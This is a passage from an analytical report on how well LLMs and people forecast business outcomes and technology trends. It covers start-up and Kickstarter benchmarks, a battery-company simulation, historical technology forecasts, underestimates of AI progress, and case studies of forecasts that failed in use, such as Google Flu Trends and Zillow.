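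Combining models did little better. Gemini and GPT-5 Mini together scored 0.77, an improvement that could be luck, and the top three models combined scored about 0.69. Running the same model ten times and adding up its wins made almost no difference on average across four models. Ten runs whose results have a correlation of 0.9 provide only about as much information as 1.1 independent runs. Averaging runs had helped Bridgewater's forecaster, probably because each run used evidence from its own search, whereas every Kickstarter run used the same summaries.

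Beating Gemini is a demanding standard, because nobody knew beforehand that it would come first. A company that picked one of the 19 models at random could expect a score of about 0.51, so it might reasonably average several strong models rather than rely on one. The researchers combined rankings only after everyone had finished, so their result does not cover managers who discuss a decision with a model before making it.

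### Start-ups and acquisitions

A Kickstarter campaign's funding total is known within weeks, but an investor in a start-up may wait seven to ten years for a sale or stock-market listing. Most researchers therefore study companies whose outcomes they already know.

*VCBench* tested nine LLMs on picking successes among past founders. Y Combinator, an American programme that funds and trains start-ups, picked successes at 1.7 times the market rate of 1.9%, and leading venture-capital firms did so at 2.9 times that rate. DeepSeek-V3, the most precise model, picked them at more than six times the market rate.

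These multiples favour the models by a wide margin, but the professional investors had a different task. They made real deals before anyone knew the outcomes, while the models' training data may have included some of those outcomes. Investors can also back only companies that will accept their money, and may sensibly choose a venture with a small chance of an enormous return over one with a larger chance of a modest return. The results are a good reason to try the models for screening, but they do not show that a fund run by DeepSeek would have earned more.

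*YC Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) shortened the wait for results by predicting how start-ups would be doing just before Y Combinator presented them to investors, about three months after funding them. The test covered the 196 companies in the winter 2026 group. A simple predictor counted how many Google results had mentioned each company's web domain before the application deadline. The 20 most-mentioned companies included 6 of the 11 known to have strong early sales, users or similar signs of demand, while a random 20 would have included about one. The five it missed sold specialised products to other businesses and had little public presence.

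The predictor also found 14 of the 20 companies with the highest overall scores, but that figure is partly circular. If a company had disclosed no business results, its score came from later Google mentions. This was true of at least eight of the 14, so the predictor had mostly used early publicity to predict later publicity. Benhenda tested no LLMs or investors. The benchmark could become a useful prospective contest, especially if someone later checks whether its three-month scores predict which companies succeed.

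Qu, Kumar and Tong (2026), in *The Role of Predictions in Acquisition Decision Making*, trained machine-learning models on 10,590 acquisitions by American companies up to 2012. They then predicted how the stock market had reacted to 2,647 later deals, using 286 facts about the companies, the deal and the conditions at the time. The deals managers made had better predicted reactions than randomly constructed ones, which suggests that the managers' choices reflected real information. But acquirers could have gained more by dropping the deals with negative predictions.

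This is evidence that a model could help managers reject bad deals, although it also comes from a backtest. The outcome measured was the share-price reaction to the announcement, which reflects what investors expected of a merger, not how it turned out. A battery maker's share price could rise when it announces the purchase of a sodium-battery start-up, even if the company later fails to make the cells.

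### Running a simulated battery company

Choosing a strategy also involves committing money over several years while competitors and technologies change. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested AI on this kind of decision using Back Bay Battery, a business-school simulation whose problem closely resembles our battery maker's. The player runs a company for eight years. About 80% of its initial revenue comes from an established type of battery and 20% from supercapacitors, an emerging rival technology. Each year the player forecasts sales, sets prices and divides a small research budget between the two.

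The established business earns reliable profits until about the fourth year, when foreign competition reduces its sales. Supercapacitors need several years of focused research before demand takes off. A player who ignores them can make good profits but end with a shrinking company, while one who invests too heavily in them at the start runs out of money. Players can also be "fired" for repeated losses or badly wrong sales forecasts. Players usually score highest when they protect the old business and make modest, early investments in the new one.

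Allen and McDonald ran 21 proprietary and 13 open models through the simulation. Because teaching notes for it are public, the researchers renamed the company, products and customers, and rewrote the introduction. When they checked six models, four could explain how to win the original simulation, but none gave useful advice when asked about it under its new name.

The score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from supercapacitors. The researchers compared the models with the first attempts of 249 MBA students between 2018 and 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the students' average. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 were newer and stronger on most other tests but scored below the students' average. The open models generally did worse than the proprietary ones.

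GPT-5 and the similar models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made high profits but invested too little in supercapacitors. In one run, GPT-5 paused all research on them because of "long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements". The results were similar in an easier mode without firing, so harsh rules do not explain the underinvestment. When the researchers told the models to focus on the emerging technology, GPT-5 improved slightly, but o3-mini, the previous winner, overinvested in supercapacitors and did much worse.

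The choice of score matters because the standard instructions did not tell the models what to maximise. Two of the score's three parts rewarded growth, so a model that aimed for profit would lose points for a defensible choice. The students had no stated goal either, but their course covered how new technologies displace old ones, which probably prepared them to invest in supercapacitors. They also played at home without supervision, and some in the later years may have used AI. Allen and McDonald treat the students as context for the comparison between models, not as a controlled test of humans against AI.

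Running one simulation many times also measures skill at only one problem with a known solution. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, so it cannot show how today's models would perform. Still, the study suggests that if the battery maker's managers ask a model how to divide research money between lithium and sodium, they should state how much they value profit now against a strong position in 2035, and check whether the advice changes when they reword the request.

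### The objection that strategy needs new theories

Some strategy scholars doubt that better scores on such tests would show that AI can choose the best strategies. Teppo Felin, Todd Zenger and Matthias Holweg argue that the best strategies start from a new causal theory, a belief about how an action would produce a valuable result. Suppose a manager at the battery maker believes that drivers reject cheap batteries mainly because they fear the cost of replacing them, and that a lifetime guarantee would therefore sell cars with sodium batteries. No company has offered such a guarantee, so there are no sales figures to show whether the manager is right. If past data made the opportunity obvious, rivals would probably have taken it already.

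In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, a debate published by Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026), Felin asks readers to imagine an LLM trained on every scientific text available in 1633, when the Church put Galileo on trial. Most of those texts placed the Earth at the centre of the universe, so the model's output would contradict Galileo. Felin argues that an LLM asked about an unusual strategy can likewise only repeat what most people already think.

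He supports this with two studies of investing. Bonelli (2025) found that venture capitalists who adopted machine learning and similar tools shifted their investments towards start-ups resembling past successes. They became better at predicting ordinary outcomes but less likely to back the unusual companies that became rare, major successes. Gius (2025) found that disagreement among judges was the best predictor of a start-up's success, which suggests that averaging their opinions could hide the most promising ventures.

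Bonelli's result is a serious reason for caution when training a model on past winners. It is weaker evidence about an LLM that can read a founder's reasons for expecting the future to differ. Gius's result could even support the case for AI, because if disagreement reliably predicts success, a program can measure it and use it as a feature.

Felipe Csaszar, who led the Kickstarter study, replies in the same debate that people also learn only from the past. A program can do without a flash of insight if it can generate a vast number of possible strategies and evaluate each one, as chess programs do when they combine a rough judgement of positions with a very large search. Karim Lakhani, another contributor, adds that most innovation recombines existing knowledge, and that even the Wright brothers built on 30 years of earlier research. He thinks AI should be compared with a fallible human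 expert. By that standard the example of 1633 counts less against AI, since most educated people of the time would have failed the test too.

Csaszar's comparison with chess is weak because a chess program can check its judgement against millions of finished games, while a company gets very few results from major strategic decisions, and they arrive slowly. A program that evaluates strategies poorly could search through a million of them and may just find the ones it overrates most. Csaszar accepts that AI will not learn strategy without better ways to measure success.

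The Kickstarter results count against the strongest form of Felin's claim, that an LLM can provide nothing useful about the future beyond a summary of how people talk about it. The projects were new, and the models predicted real differences in how much money they would raise. But the founders had already thought of the products, and the models only had to choose between them. The success of the physical-product rule also suggests that a forecaster could do well using familiar patterns alone.

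### What test would separate the two views?

An introductory essay in the same journal issue, also titled *Can AI Do Strategy?*, sorts strategic questions into four levels by the causal reasoning they require. The table applies these levels to the battery maker.

| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What will happen if this continues? | How many sodium cells will rivals sell next year? |
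| 2 | What happens if we take a familiar action? | How would a 5% price cut affect our sales? |
| 3 | What would happen if we did something new to us? | Would leasing batteries work for us as it has in another industry? |
| 4 | What new model of the business would make a desired future possible? | What would make drivers prefer a sodium car? |

The Kickstarter tournament is at the first level, and Felin's objection is mainly about the fourth. The essay does not settle whether AI must learn causal reasoning to do well at the higher levels or could succeed there by prediction and search alone.

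The two views lead to different predictions about choosing ventures. If Felin is right, the models' advantage should shrink or reverse as ventures become less like earlier ones, and the models should be especially likely to miss unusual ventures that become great successes. If Csaszar is right, strong models should keep their advantage. Researchers could test this by collecting new ventures, recording how unusual each one is before anyone knows whether it will succeed, and having models and experienced investors rank them from the same information.

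Such a test would have to be large. Suppose 2% of ventures become unusual successes, and models would pick out 50% of them and investors 30%. Among 1,000 ventures, the models would pick out 10 of the 20 successes and the investors 6, a gap that luck could easily produce. Among 5,000 ventures, they would pick out 50 and 30 of the 100 successes, which would be fairly convincing. The researchers would also have to wait years for the outcomes.

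The ability to invent strategies needs a separate test. The existing evidence consists mostly of ratings. In an earlier study by Csaszar and two co-authors, for example, investors preferred an LLM's business plans to those entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading accelerator, but plans that impress investors can still fail. A better test would give people and models the same brief, fund a random selection of proposals from each, hide the source from the teams that carry them out, and compare the profits several years later. If the models' most unusual proposals earned as much as people's, Felin's objection would be hard to defend. If only their conventional proposals did, the battery maker could still use a model to sort proposals, but would need people to come up with the idea its rivals had missed.

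## How well have people and machines foreseen new technologies?

Forecasting new technology means saying what will exist and when, often decades ahead. Researchers who checked old forecasts have reported results ranging from fewer than half coming true to "respectably high" accuracy. In recent forecasts, both people and AI systems have mostly expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. AI systems have also scored poorly on a new test of spotting the early signs of later trends.

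### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each prediction on a five-point scale. Ratings of 1 and 2 were for remarkable and good predictions that had come true, 3 meant "not yet", and the other two were for predictions that were wrong or baffling. Albright counted a prediction as correct if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% were correct by this measure.

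This rule is fairly strict. If six judges give a prediction a 2 and two give it a 3, the average is 2.25 and the prediction fails, even though three-quarters of the panel thought it had come true. The judges disagreed a great deal, especially about vague predictions such as new techniques for keeping fit.

The best-rated predictions included cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst. About 80% of the predictions on computers and communication were correct, so accuracy in the other fields was considerably lower than the overall figure.

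Kahn and Wiener had been far more confident. They wrote that a responsible expert would call each innovation very likely by 2000, and that they would probably agree in 90% to 95% of cases. Their book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have accepted even bets, "give or take a factor of five". Those odds correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they presumably gave the first 100 more than 83%. They also denied trying to predict the future, however, and Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considers whether they meant something weaker. If they gave each of the first 100 a 92.5% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score would be 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

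The 45% is harder to judge as a measure of skill because there is no baseline. As Muehlhauser points out, nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely each innovation seemed. A forecaster can also raise a hit rate by choosing easy predictions. In Dan Luu's *Futurist predictions*, which scores well-known forecasters, the economist Bryan Caplan gets 100%, mostly by making very conservative predictions and taking the other side of people's bad bets. The software engineer Steve Yegge gets only 50%, although Luu considers his general vision of the future quite accurate.

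Albright's figure also measures precision, not recall, so it leaves out every technology that Kahn and Wiener failed to list.

Older predictions did about as well. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) checked predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Experts on the particular technology were no more accurate than anyone else. Predictions of a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions of the technology itself, which is discouraging for the battery maker, since it mostly wants to know how sodium-ion cells would affect its sales.

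### Experts for whether, trends for when

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested whether nine features of a forecast were related to its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. However, the experts' forecasts included the most events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

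This conclusion depends on two definitions, which Mullins (2018) sets out in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, a later study based on the team's methods. An event is "realised" if it has happened. The forecast is a "success" only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date. Suppose the battery maker predicts in 2026 that sodium-ion cells will reach a tenth of the car-battery market in 2036. The forecast succeeds if they reach that share between 2033 and 2039. If they reach it in 2045, the event is realised but the forecast has failed.

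Forecasts of whether something will happen are easier to get right than forecasts of when, because they still count as correct if the event arrives decades late. Experts may also have chosen safer events to predict. Even so, it is sensible to ask experts what is possible and use cost trends to estimate the timing. The battery maker could ask electrochemists whether sodium-ion cells can ever store enough energy for a family car, then use cost curves to estimate when they might be cheap enough.

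Mullins applied the definitions to forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on subjects including energy, population and the economy as well as technology. The 16 source documents, including *The Year 2000*, contained 761 forecasts clear enough to assess. The researchers established the outcomes of 435 (57%) and analysed 423 after removing outliers. Every forecasting method did better than uninformed guessing, and forecasts based on trends did better than those based on expert opinion.

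Forecasts in this long-range sample were no more accurate at one horizon than at another, partly because the scoring rule gives longer forecasts a wider window. The window is six years wide for a ten-year forecast and 18 years wide for a 30-year forecast. Longer forecasts can therefore succeed as often as shorter ones even if their errors, in years, are much larger.

In both studies, the predicted events were about as likely to happen early as late, so a company could not have improved these forecasts by always adding a few years to the predicted date. Mullins also tried and failed to build a model that would predict which forecasts would be accurate.

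The most favourable verdict comes from military technology. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, assessed what several authors had predicted in the 1990s for 2020, and called the accuracy "respectably high". They published two years before the target date, so they had to judge some technologies early. Their verdict is also hard to compare with Albright's 45%, because military technology may be easier to forecast or they may have scored the forecasts more generously. Kott and Perconti want researchers to assess such forecasts continuously, and warn that this will be less useful if each group scores them differently.

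### Forecasts of AI progress

Fye and colleagues found, as Albright had, that forecasts about computers were more accurate than most. Their data could not explain why, though computing's unusually steady trends may have helped. Forecasts of AI also went well for a time. In one survey, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years later, in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander judged their overall sense of the pace "just right".

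Later forecasts did much worse. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, including superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI reached a gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the domain experts 8.6%. Across the 38 questions settled by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both clearly beat educated members of the public.

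The next famous miss was also in mathematics. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems. On 8 September, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that OpenAI had solved one by showing that the equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up".

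Progress on other measures was also faster than forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. The table combines some of these predictions with the two mathematics forecasts above.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold level by July 2025 (made in 2022) | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Happened |
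| Year AI solves a major open maths problem (made in December 2024) | About 2054, the median of over 1,000 AI researchers | September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, at the end of 2026 (made in August 2025) | 32%, Todd's own forecast | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
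| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 (made that summer) | 5% (leading human and AI forecasters) | Happened |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have produced quite good forecasts. Expertise seems to have helped more here than it did in Wise's sample. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* also says that AI experts have predicted AI's course better than superforecasters have.

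Not every forecast underestimated the pace of change. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue for the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

### Why were the forecasts too slow?

The wording of the questions could be part of the explanation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave a 2% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027. The question counted a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognised the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance by mathematicians. Mayland therefore considered 2027 almost impossible, but gave a 40% chance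 by 2030 and 80% by 2040.

By that rule, the September 2026 solution cannot count until late 2028 at the earliest, and Mayland's 2% could still earn an excellent score. The award for the only Millennium problem solved before AI's result came seven years after publication. Besides a correct proof, an earlier Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), required the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. The median date given by its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

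The 5% forecast for 2026 is hard to justify by the question's wording. If that question had used the Clay Institute's rule, nothing first published in 2026 could have counted that year, so even 5% would have been too high. Wording also cannot explain why the panel that answered Mayland's question gave only about 20% for 2030. Mayland suspected that some members had overlooked a remark from early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. AI at a rival company solved one about 20 months after his remark.

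A second explanation is that forecasters misread the trend. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd did not know in early 2025 whether the faster pace would last. Many of Todd's forecasts were about halfway between the old pace and the new one. Todd also underestimated how quickly low benchmark scores can rise. If a score of 2% doubles every six months, it reaches 32% after two years. A forecaster who sees the first rise, from 2% to 4%, and expects another two points every six months would predict only 10%. The gap grows until the doubling stops, which must happen before the score reaches 100%.

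Forecasters may also have misjudged what makes a problem hard for a machine. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem by the end of 2027, partly in the belief that original insight might be much harder than solving difficult problems with known answers. Mayland had worried about this kind of error, because problems that take people years of deep thought might be relatively easy for a system with enormous computing power.

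Some experts who spoke to Alexander doubt that there is anything to explain. Events given a 5% chance sometimes happen, so a single surprise proves little. Several surprises prove less than they seem to if they share a cause. Suppose ten measures of AI each have a 20% chance of beating expectations. All ten would do so about once in ten million tries if they were independent, but one time in five if they all depended only on whether AI progress speeds up.

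This is a good reason not to count the table's rows as separate failures, since better models raise benchmark scores and revenue together. It is less convincing as a defence of the whole record, because the forecasts were too low in 2022, 2024, 2025 and 2026, and forecasters had time to adjust after each surprise. However, people tend to compile lists of failures after noticing them, so a fairer test would score every forecast that a panel made about AI, including the dull ones that were right.

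In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters and experts who underestimated AI progress overestimated improvements in climate technology, which is closer to the battery maker's business. The battery maker should therefore not assume that every technology will arrive earlier than forecast.

Extending trends more boldly also has limits. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that some people predicted AI's abilities well by taking steep trend lines seriously, but did worse on politics, geopolitics and culture. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* was right that programs that predict text would become chatbots and then agents, but most of its political forecasts failed. Similarly, a trend line could accurately forecast the cost of sodium-ion cells but miss a new tariff.

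### BackTrend: can AI systems spot the early signs?

All of these forecasts concerned developments that someone had already named. *BackTrend* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to finding weak signals. It gave AI systems a research topic that was well established by 2024 and asked which little-noticed ideas from 2019 to 2023 had later become important to that topic. The systems were supposed to use only evidence from before 2024.

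The 25 topics, all in AI, came from the European Commission's list of weak signals for 2024. Zhou and colleagues treated them as mature by then, which is reasonable for "large language models" but less obvious for some narrower topics. They collected about 278,000 papers on the topics. An LLM then extracted candidate ideas, which were either research problems or methods, from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. The researchers merged candidates with similar embeddings and calculated each one's yearly share of the papers on its topic.

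A candidate had to pass four tests, which the researchers call gates:

- Its share had to follow a rising exponential curve from some starting year up to 2023.
- It had to be rare before that starting year.
- It could not surge and then fade before the end of 2023.
- Its share in 2024 had to be at least 1.2 times its highest earlier share.

For example, an idea that rose from 0.1% of a topic's papers in 2020 to 1.0% in 2023 would need to reach at least 1.2% in 2024 to pass. A total of 125 candidates passed. Two of the researchers then checked each candidate's papers and relevance, and the team chose 66 as signals. One was retrieval-augmented language models, which look up documents before answering. Seven of the 25 topics had no signal.

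For the last gate, the researchers counted papers up to 2023 if their abstracts matched the idea. For 2024, they instead counted papers that cited at least one of the idea's early papers, because an idea's name often changes as it spreads. But a paper can cite an early one only in passing, so some of the apparent growth in 2024 may come from the change in what they counted.

The seven AI systems included general LLMs, models that received relevant papers, and agents that could run their own searches. Each had to list at least ten problems and ten methods for a topic, from most to least confident. Another LLM checked which predictions matched the validated signals, and human judges gave similar scores.

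DeepSeek-R1 did best, with an F1 of 10.1%. Its top ten predictions covered 18.5% of the validated signals on average. The newer GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 5.7% and covered 14.4% of the signals. Every system was better at finding problems than methods. One agent's coverage rose from 6.6% with no search to 18.2% with eight rounds, but was only 10.4% with no limit on searching.

The F1 score makes the systems look worse than they were, because they had to give far more predictions than there were signals to find. The researchers scored 30 lists, 16 of which had only one validated signal. A system that found that signal with one of its ten predictions would have 100% recall but 10% precision, giving an F1 of 18%. If a system gave ten predictions for every list and matched each signal once, its average F1 would be about 33%. Coverage is a clearer measure because it does not have this problem, and by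 that measure the best system still missed more than four-fifths of the signals.

Some of the predictions that matched no validated signal may still have been good. Zhou and colleagues showed 100 of the 589 unmatched predictions to two people who did not have the list of validated signals. One judged 57% of them plausible as early signals, and the other 49%. If one of a system's ten predictions matches a validated signal and half of the other nine are also genuine signals, its true precision is 55% instead of 10%. But a plausible idea may not have grown, and the two people did not put these predictions through the four gates. Finding other good signals also would not make up for missing the validated ones if a company needed those.

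Leakage could also have made the scores too high. The general LLMs, including DeepSeek-R1, had learned from text written after 2023, and the researchers could only instruct them to ignore it. For the other systems, the researchers could filter the search results. Zhou and colleagues argue that any leakage would have raised the scores, so it cannot explain why they are low. The researchers also told the systems which topics had matured, which a real horizon scanner, such as a battery maker looking for rivals in 2019, would have had to guess.

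BackTrend did not test people, such as AI researchers or professional horizon scanners, on the same task, so its results cannot show whether the systems do worse than people. Coverage of 18.5% might be poor, or it might be better than most experts could manage. BackTrend also leaves out older detection programs that count words or citations, because they do not produce lists of early signals for a given topic.

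A fair human test on the same signals is no longer possible, because anyone who knows the field also knows what became popular in 2024. Researchers could instead have people and programs list early signals in battery chemistry now, without naming the topics that will mature, and score both sets of lists in 2031.

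## Why do forecasts fail once an organisation relies on them?

A forecasting method can pass a sound test and still fail in use, because its data or its market may change afterwards, or people may react to the forecast. Errors also become more serious once managers commit money, since a mistake that would lower a researcher's leaderboard score by a few points can close a business.

### Google Flu Trends: a proxy that changed its meaning

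In 2008 Google began estimating flu levels in the US from what people searched for. It wanted to match the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on doctor visits for flu-like illness, which typically came out two weeks late. In early 2013 Google's estimate was more than double the CDC's figure.

Searches are a proxy for flu, and poorly chosen terms can weaken the link between the two. Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with only 1,152 data points, so many terms were bound to match by chance. They removed some that followed the seasons, such as searches about high-school basketball, but others probably remained.

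Google also kept changing its search engine. In 2011 it began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever". Both changes could have increased flu searches without any increase in flu. Google Flu Trends overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, a follow-up to a March 2014 analysis in *Science*, attributes the errors at least partly to such changes and to the engineers' decision not to use earlier CDC reports.

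Those reports would have improved Google's estimates. In the 2014 analysis, a simple model that estimated current flu from the delayed CDC figures and the time of year had an average error 36% lower than Google's. Adding Google's estimates to the model made its error 52% lower than Google's, so the searches did contain useful information.

Regular monitoring could have caught the problem early. If errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, eight in a row in the same direction will happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Google could have checked for such a run because official figures arrived every week. A battery maker that uses web searches to estimate future demand for sodium-ion cars might wait years for sales figures to check its estimates against.

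### Zillow: a modest error on a very large bet

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 to renovate and resell. It had to predict each house's sale price some months ahead. Such predictions are vulnerable to distribution shift, a change in the world that makes new data differ from the data a model learned from.

In November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close its house-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It had reduced the stated value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter.

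The $304 million was only about 7.5% of what the houses had cost, but Zillow owned a great many houses. Zillow Group's accounts show that its inventory grew from $491 million to $3.76 billion in nine months, while borrowing under its credit facilities rose from $670 million to $2.67 billion. The same percentage error on the $491 million inventory would have cost about $37 million. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 in the third quarter alone.

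Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices, which he said "far exceeds what we anticipated". The housing market had changed. Zillow seems to have been most active in homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000. Yearly growth in the number of these homes sold fell from 48% in May 2021 to about 3% that autumn, according to Bank of America figures cited by Fortune (2021).

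Investors who are suing Zillow give a different account, which is summarised in a 2024 court order included in Zillow Group (2026), a filing to the US Supreme Court. They allege that Zillow started "Project Ketchup" to catch up with its competitors, and that managers in the project raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%. They also allege that Zillow cut contractors' pay, so many contractors turned down work and unsold houses piled up. No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* lists a trial date of September 2027. If managers often added close to 7%, their decisions could explain most of the write-down, and the algorithm may have been fairly accurate.

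A company that buys houses can lose money even if its price forecasts have no average error. Suppose two houses are each worth $300,000, and Zillow's algorithm values one at $285,000 and the other at $315,000. A test covering both houses would find an average error of zero. But if Zillow offers those amounts and only the second owner accepts, it overpays by $15,000 on the one house it buys.

A company can limit such losses by first deciding how much it can afford to lose. If that is $100 million and prices could plausibly come in 10% below forecast, it should hold no more than $1 billion of houses. It can also lower its offers to allow for error, although fewer owners will accept them. According to Fortune (2021), Barton said the business would be consistently profitable only at a large scale, so neither remedy suited Zillow's plan. The battery maker would face the same difficulty if sodium-ion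 cells were profitable only when made in a very large factory.

### When habits change overnight

The French electricity company EDF forecasts demand from the calendar, the weather and recent consumption, normally with an average error of about 1%. When France went into lockdown in March 2020, the error rose to about 5% for several weeks, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) explains that EDF's models assumed people would behave as they had before. During lockdown, weekday demand followed a pattern more like a Saturday's.

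Models that updated themselves as each day's data arrived brought accuracy close to normal. Italy had gone into lockdown a week before France, so Italian data were also used to adjust the French forecasts from the first day.

A model that adapts quickly also reacts to noise. Suppose it updates its estimate of demand each day by

new estimate = old estimate + α × (latest demand − old estimate)

If a forecast gives weight α to each new observation, and demand suddenly drops and stays at the new level, a share (1 − α)ⁿ of the resulting error remains after n updates. With α = 0.1, 48% of the error is left after a week of daily updates. Raising α to 0.5 leaves less than 1%, but in normal times random daily variation then adds about six times as much variance to the estimate as it does with α = 0.1. Obst and colleagues let one of their models change much faster at the start of the lockdown than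 at other times, but they knew when the lockdown had begun.

About 35% of the banks surveyed for the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models used by UK banks?* (2021) said the pandemic had harmed their models' performance, though the survey did not measure by how much. The Bank recommended replacing one-off checks with more continuous monitoring. Ordinary policy changes can also make forecasts fail. For example, the pretrained model TimesFM-3 extended the interest-rate cuts of 2024 much too far into 2025 and 2026.

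Retraining has limits even when data are plentiful. *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (2021) points out that nobody could tell which lockdown habits would last, and that the disrupted months also distorted the yearly pattern for later forecasts. Obst and colleagues had 48 readings a day to learn from, whereas a battery maker with one average price a year might need several years to recognise that a trend had broken.

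### Patents, secrets and publicity

Patent data are always out of date because applications usually stay secret for 18 months after filing. If companies are doubling their sodium-battery filings every year, the newest published applications reflect a filing rate only about 35% of today's. An analyst can avoid some confusion by dating patents from their first filing, but still cannot see the filings from the missing months.

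Companies also have reasons to patent more or less than they invent. One might file dozens of patents around a single cathode to obstruct its rivals, while another keeps its coating process secret because a patent would make it public. Subsidies can also distort patent counts, as in China, where local governments paid companies to apply for patents until the national patent office ordered an end to the practice in 2021. Counting related patents as one invention reduces the distortion from repeated filings. Job adverts or equipment purchases may reveal a secret project, but only after the company has begun to expand it.

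News coverage also exaggerates in other ways. A single announcement by a large car maker can lead to hundreds of articles, and companies sometimes use a fashionable term just to attract attention. In December 2017, the soft-drinks company Long Island Iced Tea Corporation renamed itself Long Blockchain, and its share price nearly tripled in a day. A program that counted companies mentioning blockchain would have included it. Researchers can also describe old work in new terms when funding becomes available for a popular subject.

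Attention to a technology may not lead to its adoption. In 2003 US President George W. Bush proposed spending $1.2 billion on hydrogen research, hoping that a child born that year could have a hydrogen-powered first car. Car makers built prototypes, and Toyota put a fuel-cell car on sale in 2014. But according to the International Energy Agency, there were only about 72,000 fuel-cell vehicles in the world at the end of 2022, while buyers bought more than 10 million electric cars that year alone. A count of papers, patents and news stories in the 2000s would have shown a growing field, but not that drivers would have few places to refuel.

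Analysts should therefore track attention to a technology separately from its use. For sodium-ion cells, they could count articles in one series, and vehicle registrations and binding orders in another. They could also remove duplicate news stories. Usage figures are harder to inflate, but they arrive late, so a company that waits for them loses much of its early warning.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

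A forecast about a technology can affect how much people invest in it, and so whether the forecast comes true. From the 1990s, chip makers and their suppliers drew up shared plans to keep up with Moore's law, and the law's later accuracy was partly because of those plans.

Suppose sodium-ion cells would take 4% of the car-battery market by 2030 if investors expected them to fail completely. Each percentage point in a widely believed forecast attracts enough investment to add half a point, so

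actual share = 4% + 0.5 × forecast share

If analysts forecast a share of 4%, the outcome is 6%, and if they forecast 12%, it is 10%. Only a forecast of 8% comes exactly true, and it does so because people believed it. The analysts would look skilful, but the share would have been lower if they had said nothing.

Forecasts can also defeat themselves. If analysts predict that lithium will become expensive, mining companies open new mines, which lowers the price. In an invented market where

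actual price = $36 − 0.8 × forecast price

a forecast of $30 per kilogram leads to a price of $12. If everyone then expects $12, few companies open mines and the price rises to $26.40. The only forecast that comes true is $20, but a model that learns from past prices could mistake these swings for a natural cycle.

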